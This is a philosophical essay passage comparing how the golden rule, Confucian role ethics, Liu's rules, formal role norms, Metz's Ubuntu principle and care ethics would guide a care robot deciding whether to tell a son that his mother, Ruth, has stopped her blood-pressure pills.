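### One assistant with many roles

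Seok wanted designers to give a system a social role and let it learn from that starting point, but a general assistant has more than one role. To use Wen and colleagues' format for role norms, a designer would have to give the assistant and its user several pairs of roles and add a rule for choosing among them.

Combining the rules of every role doesn't work. Friends avoid tracking what they owe each other, but shop assistants have to track what customers owe, so an assistant that obeyed the prohibitions of both roles could hardly sell anything. If it used the permissions of both, it could comfort Thandi and, five minutes later, use what she had said to sell her a revision course. Earp and colleagues similarly fear that malicious developers could use AI companions to influence what people buy or how they vote. A partial solution is to choose one role for each request and prevent the assistant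 from using what it learned as a confidant to sell things.

Earp and colleagues suggest giving each system a clear main role and a few limited secondary ones. Their example is a tutor that can offer some emotional support without becoming a friend. The system would remind users of its role when they pushed beyond it, and the company would periodically ask them what they thought the role was. This is sensible for a tutoring app, but less helpful for an assistant that people buy because it can do many different things.

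It is also unclear who may assign a role. The company that makes the model, the school that deploys it and Thandi herself all have some claim to do so, and her parents may too. New training methods make roles easier to assign. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to train models to follow unfamiliar principles supplied at the time of use. Answers from these models beat those from ordinary system prompts in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons. A school could use this method to have a model follow a careful account of what a tutor owes a pupil, and a debt collector could use it just as easily with an account of his own trade.

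A reasonable arrangement would make it easier to remove one of an assistant's roles than to add one. Thandi should be able to tell her tutor to stop asking how she feels, and it should stop unless she seems to be in danger. If she asks it to be her best friend, her wish alone isn't enough, because the school chose a tutor and may have promised her parents one. Earp and colleagues mention that adults could also authorize an assistant in advance to override them in certain circumstances, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast. This answers part of the worry about paternalism, because the adult would have chosen to give the assistant that authority.

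An assistant's role can also change without anyone deciding to change it. If Thandi talks to her tutor about her feelings on forty evenings and it remembers every conversation, it has become something like a confidant, however the school describes it in its instructions. Under Relate, the tutor would probably move from tier 1 to tier 2, and the school would then have to watch for dependence.

A fixed instruction may not solve this. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared how people and language models respond when the details of a moral scenario change. Many models gave close relationships less weight than people did. When a scenario included an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were at risk, changes in the other details strongly affected people's judgments but barely affected the models'. A tutor told to avoid personal matters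 might therefore keep to chemistry when Thandi hints that she doesn't want to be alive tomorrow. The school should write an exception for suicide risk into the role from the start, and test it with hints as well as plain statements.

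## One care robot's decision under each set of principles

Thandi's tutor had to work out which role it was in. A care robot may have to do the same with two people at once who expect different things from it. The following case is fictional.

Ruth is 82, lives alone and thinks clearly. Her son Daniel bought her a home-care robot and relies on the report it sends him every Sunday, which has a line about her medication. On Thursday the robot notices that Ruth hasn't taken her blood-pressure pills for eight days. She asks it not to tell Daniel. Her blood pressure is too high, but she doesn't need an ambulance.

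The robot could tell Daniel, tell her doctor, leave the pills out of the report, or falsely report that she has taken them. It could also talk to her first. Leaving the line blank would make Daniel wonder why, because he expects to see something there.

### Changing places with Ruth and Daniel

Applying the positive golden rule requires someone's wishes and a choice of whose place to take. The robot has no wishes, so its designer supplies her own. In Ruth's place she would want privacy, and in Daniel's she would want the truth, so the rule requires the robot both to keep the secret and to reveal it. She could avoid the contradiction by taking only the place of the person talking to the robot, but the rule gives no reason to do that. Her wishes may also differ from Ruth's. If she would want someone to save her from her own stubbornness, she will build a robot that tells Daniel.

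Applying the negative rule requires a list of unwelcome acts and a decision about whether omissions count. Ruth doesn't want the robot to tell Daniel, so it may not. It also may not send him a false report, since hardly anyone wants one. If omissions don't count, the robot may leave the line blank and say nothing, even if her blood pressure rises for months. If omissions do count, withholding the information wrongs Daniel too, and the contradiction returns.

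The rule in *Zhongyong* 13 is to serve one's father as one would want one's son to serve oneself. Applying it requires a role and someone who holds that role toward the agent. The robot has no care robot of its own, so its designer has to stand in for it again. If she thinks of the robot as Daniel's employee, she will apply the standard she has for her own employees, who should tell her the full truth, and the robot will tell Daniel what Ruth confided. If she thinks of it as Ruth's nurse, she will apply the standard she would have for her own nurse, and the robot will keep Ruth's confidence.

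This rule works much better for Daniel than for the robot, because he has real wishes to consult. If he has a daughter, he can ask himself whether he would want her to get a weekly report on his pills when he is 82. He can do this on the day he sets up the robot, before there is any secret to keep.

### Liu's rules and a set of role norms

Applying Liu's rules requires a job description and a scale of human preferences. Suppose the job is to look after Ruth's health and keep Daniel informed. CR1 puts the assigned role first, so the robot tells him. Ruth's annoyance can't prevent this, because CR2 ranks lower and concerns only what people most dislike.

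If the robot's job is only to look after Ruth's health, CR1 requires it to do something about the pills but doesn't mention Daniel. CR2 gives a weak reason for silence, since telling him would upset her. A stroke would be far worse, but CR2 covers only harm the robot inflicts, and its silence would not inflict a stroke. CR3 requires trustworthiness, and both of them are trusting the robot, Ruth with her secret and Daniel with his report. Liu cites *Analects* 1.13, on which trustworthiness must accord with righteousness, so a promise to Ruth might not bind the robot if keeping it were wrong. CR4 would have to settle whether it is wrong, but it requires only that the robot do what suits the situation. CR7 doesn't help, because nobody has asked for moral improvement and stopping the pills is hardly immoral. Ruth's doctor seems the most suitable person to tell, but that conclusion comes from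 ordinary judgment about health care.

A set of role norms needs even more from the designer, who has to write each one. In Wen and colleagues' format, she might include these two:

*StoppedPills(Ruth) ∧ Rel(Robot, Daniel, Subordinate, Supervisor) ⇒ O Tell(Robot, Daniel)*

*WantsPrivacy(Ruth) ∧ Rel(Robot, Ruth, Caregiver, Patient) ⇒ F Tell(Robot, Daniel)*

As with the patient who refused medication, Wen and colleagues' program would find only the prohibition, so the robot would keep Ruth's secret. But the designer could just as well have written Daniel's norm as a ban on withholding the information from him, which would give the robot two conflicting prohibitions. If the designer also rewrote Ruth's norm as an obligation to withhold the information, Daniel's would be the only prohibition left, and the robot would tell him.

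So the same two duties can lead to silence, deadlock or disclosure, depending on how the designer words them. She could fix this by ranking the norms, but she would then have to decide whether Ruth or Daniel comes first, which is what she wanted the norms to settle.

### Metz's principle

For Metz, the issue is what Daniel and the designer may do to Ruth through the robot. His principle is to respect people's capacity to share a way of life and care for one another. Applying it requires facts about how Ruth and Daniel get on, and a way to tell which acts are seriously unfriendly. The principle rules out a false report, because that would deceive Daniel. It also rules out letting Ruth think her secret is safe and then reporting it on Sunday.

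The robot should therefore tell Ruth at once what the report will normally include, and ask why she stopped taking the pills. If they make her dizzy, for example, it could offer to ring the doctor, who may be able to prescribe something else, or help her explain the problem to Daniel herself. Either step might mean she has nothing to hide by Sunday.

If Ruth refuses all this, the answer is much less clear. Metz permits very unfriendly treatment only to counter comparable unfriendliness, and Ruth has done nothing unfriendly. But telling a worried son about his mother's pills isn't obviously very unfriendly. Daniel's tie to Ruth gives him extra reason to help her, but not a right to know.

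Molefe objects that if we justify partiality strictly by relationships, we fail to value the individual for her own sake. A robot that reported Ruth mainly to keep mother and son close would make this mistake, because it would treat her health as a benefit to the relationship. Metz can fairly reply that solidarity means helping people for their own sake, but then the robot has no reason to prefer Daniel to the doctor.

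### What comes from the ethic and what from the designer

The table compares two versions of the case. In one, the robot's job includes reporting to Daniel. In the other, it works as Ruth's nurse and answers to her clinic.

| Principle | What the designer supplies | Robot reports to Daniel | Robot answers to the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive golden rule | Wishes, and whose place to take | Contradictory | Contradictory |
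| Negative golden rule, if omissions don't count | A list of unwelcome acts | Stay silent, but don't lie | Stay silent, but don't lie |
| *Zhongyong* 13 | A role, and what she wants from people in it | Tell Daniel | Keep it from Daniel |
| Liu's rules | A job description and a preference scale | Tell Daniel | Tell the clinic |
| Role norms | Every norm, its wording and its rank | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |
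| Metz's principle | Facts about the family, and what counts as unfriendly | Persuade Ruth first, and report only openly | Persuade Ruth to talk to the clinic |

Some of these differences come from the ethic itself. The plain golden rules give the same result in both versions because they contain no roles. Metz's principle rules out a false report, whereas Liu allows that a lie may sometimes be the more virtuous choice. Metz's principle also gives the robot a reason to talk to Ruth first, while CR1 does so only if the job description includes talking to her.

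But Ruth cares about whether Daniel finds out. Under *Zhongyong* 13 and Liu's rules, that depends mostly on whose robot it is and what job it has, and the designer decides both before any moral reasoning starts.

People who aren't applying an ethical theory reason in a similar way. *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) reports on 21 focus groups with 123 older people and carers in France, the Netherlands and the UK. The participants discussed fictional users such as Marie, who misleads her nurse about how much she walks, and Louis, who falls about once a week and won't let his robot alert his daughters-in-law. The scenarios didn't specify the robot's role, so participants assigned it one. Those who saw it as a servant expected it to obey, while those who saw it as a kind of nurse thought it shouldn't help Louis play poker online.

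Draper, Sorell and colleagues (2014), in *Ethical Dimensions of Human-Robot Interactions in the Care of Older People*, conclude that it may be unclear whom a robot with many functions should answer to. They suggest giving each robot one strict role, even if a household then needs several simpler robots. Ruth could have a pill dispenser that reports to the clinic and a companion robot that reports to nobody. This would make both machines more predictable. But if she emptied the dispenser into the sink and told only the companion robot, the clinic would believe that she was taking her pills, because the companion robot would not be required to report what she had told it.

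What Ruth agreed to probably matters more than the robot's role. Many participants thought it reasonable to hold users to an agreement they had made before the robot arrived. Daniel has a fairly strong claim to the truth if Ruth accepted weekly reports on her pills, but very little if he switched them on without telling her. Draper and Sorell recommend a trial period and say the older person should normally be able to veto who receives the data.

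How much danger Ruth is in also matters. In every focus group, the prevailing view was that the robot should call for help if Louis couldn't get up, even if he had told it not to. Draper and Sorell suggest that the robot should similarly raise an alarm about missed medication once the threat to safety is serious. Below that point, they think patients with robots should be as free to mislead their doctors as patients without them. On their view, the robot would keep Ruth's secret for now, even from the doctor. Someone medically qualified would have to set the threshold, because suddenly stopping some blood-pressure drugs is much more dangerous than stopping others.

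### What a carer's role demands

Confucian writers on care robots give advice that is more specific than Liu's rules. In *What Confucian Ethics Can Teach Us About Designing Caregiving Robots*, Elder suggests that when a patient resists taking medicine, a robot could give the reminders and keep a log for medical staff, so that the patient doesn't feel that her family has turned against her. In Ruth's case, the robot would tell the doctor but not Daniel, at least at first.

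The reasoning comes from filial piety, the virtue that Liu leaves off her list. In the *Mengzi*, the sage-king Shun marries without asking his abusive parents, partly because giving up marriage would have made him bitter toward them. Elder takes the story to mean that caring for parents includes protecting the affection that makes care possible, sometimes against the parents' wishes. Xunzi similarly holds that children should disobey if obedience would endanger their parents. This fits Ruth's case well, since keeping her secret could endanger her.

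Unlike Shun and the children Xunzi describes, the robot isn't family. Elder extends the duties to caregivers in general and treats the choice of who should object as a practical one. The objection should come from whoever is most likely to change the parent's mind without damaging the relationship, and sometimes that is a machine. In one system Elder describes, a man with dementia who approached his front door at night heard a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed, and the system alerted staff only if he went out anyway.

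A recording of Daniel's voice would suit Ruth less well, because she stopped taking her pills for a reason and didn't just forget them. Draper and Sorell warn that encouragement can be infantilising when it ignores an older person's reasons and treats her refusal as stubbornness. If the pills make Ruth dizzy, a cheerful reminder doesn't help, even one recorded by Daniel.

According to Seok, Muyskens and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper Confucian doubt about care robots, which is whether a machine programmed to serve people can form relationships with the affection, support and role-specific virtues that Confucians expect. Muyskens (2023) is blunter about AI in *The ‘carebots’ are coming*, writing that "it can perform care, but it cannot actually care." The article describes an elderly widower who thinks of ringing his busy son but talks to a robot instead, and an exhausted worker in her forties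 whose mother hasn't been doing her knee exercises. Muyskens accepts that robots could be a welcome addition to care for the elderly, but worries that they will replace real relationships, including difficult ones like the one between the worker and her mother.

Daniel's report could have that effect. If he reads on Sunday that his mother has taken her pills, he may feel that he has looked after her, even if he hasn't spoken to her all week. *Too Perfect to Be Like a Human?* similarly warns that emotional AI may weaken families' sense of responsibility for their elders. From this point of view, whether the robot tells Daniel or keeps quiet, it is a poor substitute for a son who visits often enough to notice that his mother is dizzy. A designer can't make him visit, but she could replace the chart in his report with a reminder to ring his mother.

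A robot also can't answer for what it does. *Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare* (2026), which draws on Eriksson's theory of nursing, argues that responsibility in care includes answering to the people affected by one's actions, so it stays with carers, designers and institutions. If a human carer kept Ruth's secret and Ruth then had a stroke, the carer would have to face Daniel. The robot would risk nothing, so its promise of silence is worth less to Ruth than it sounds. This is a good reason to bring in a person who can take responsibility, such as the doctor, before the danger grows.

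A human confidant may not always be better. Draper and Sorell point out that a robot isn't nosy and doesn't judge the people it serves, which some older people may prefer. Ruth might never have told a human carer about the pills.

### Whether a well-informed golden rule gives the same answers

The golden rule might settle this case without any appeal to roles. Someone who applies it carefully will imagine being Ruth, an independent woman whose son worries about her, and then being Daniel, who paid for a robot so that he wouldn't have to worry. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that a person who fully imagined being each person involved, with that person's wishes, could weigh all those wishes as if they were their own and reach a single answer. That would remove the contradiction in the simple positive rule.

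People often apply the rule in this informed way. One French care worker in Draper and Sorell's study told clients who complained about lateness to imagine that something had happened to them and the carer left after half an hour because somebody else was waiting. The clients could understand this without knowing Confucian ethics. In Ruth's case, a robot following an informed golden rule would probably ask her why she stopped, involve the doctor, and avoid lying to Daniel, much as it would under Elder's or Metz's principles.

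The objection is therefore mostly right about this case. The difference appears when the wishes change but the roles stay the same. Suppose Daniel finds his mother tiresome and would rather not hear about her health. If only wishes count, the robot has almost no reason to tell him, since neither of them wants it to. A Confucian would think that a son ought to know, and that his indifference makes the matter worse. Or suppose Daniel is so anxious that his wish to know is stronger than Ruth's wish for privacy. Weighing wishes favours telling him, but a nurse's duty of confidentiality is no weaker because a relative is frantic.

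A defender of the golden rule could count only the wishes that a good son or a reasonable patient would have. This gives the right answers, but it builds the duties of sons and patients into the rule before anyone imagines changing places. A person who applies the golden rule already knows roughly what duties sons and nurses have, and may not notice using that knowledge, but a robot that reasons from written rules has it only if somebody writes it down.

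### Whether Western ethics lacks relationships

Western thought also includes ethics based on relationships, so a designer doesn't have to look to China or Africa for one. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus taught that people can discover their duties from names such as "son" and "brother", and F. H. Bradley's essay "My Station and Its Duties" (1876) ties much of morality to a person's place in a community. Medical confidentiality is a duty that comes with a role and is owed to a particular patient. Draper and Sorell's European participants relied on it when they said that Louis's doctor could see his readings but his daughters-in-law shouldn't.

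The clearest counterexample is the ethics of care, which Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings developed in the United States in the 1980s. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* (2025) lists Joan Tronto's four elements of good care, which are easy to apply to Ruth. Attentiveness means noticing that she has stopped taking her pills and finding out why. Responsibility means that somebody takes on the problem. Competence means that this person can solve it, which suggests the doctor. Responsiveness means checking how Ruth reacts to the new arrangement. These steps lead to nearly the same conduct as Metz's principle, without any reference to Ubuntu.

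Western care ethicists have also independently reached the main Confucian doubt about robots. *The Increasing Centrality of Robotic Technology in the Context of Nursing Care* (2021) reports Virginia Held's view that nursing is a reciprocal relationship between patient and caregiver, so machines cannot take part in it. *Care ethics and the transformation of care* (2026) says that the main moral concern of care ethics is the structure of caregiving itself. Someone who took that seriously would ask why Ruth's care depends on a Sunday report at all.

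A more modest claim for the Confucian approach still holds, which is that its texts cover one relevant relationship, between an adult child and an ageing parent, in much more detail than care ethics does. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* considers care ethics poorly suited to guiding humanoid care robots, and cites Aimee van Wynsberghe's remark that it began as a perspective from which to theorize rather than a finished theory. Elder notes that European ideas of paternalism tend to treat the old person as a child, whereas filial piety assumes that she is still the parent. Filial piety also comes with advice on when to disobey her, who should object and in what tone of voice. A designer could use that advice for Ruth's robot without believing that Western ethics offers no guidance on mothers and sons.
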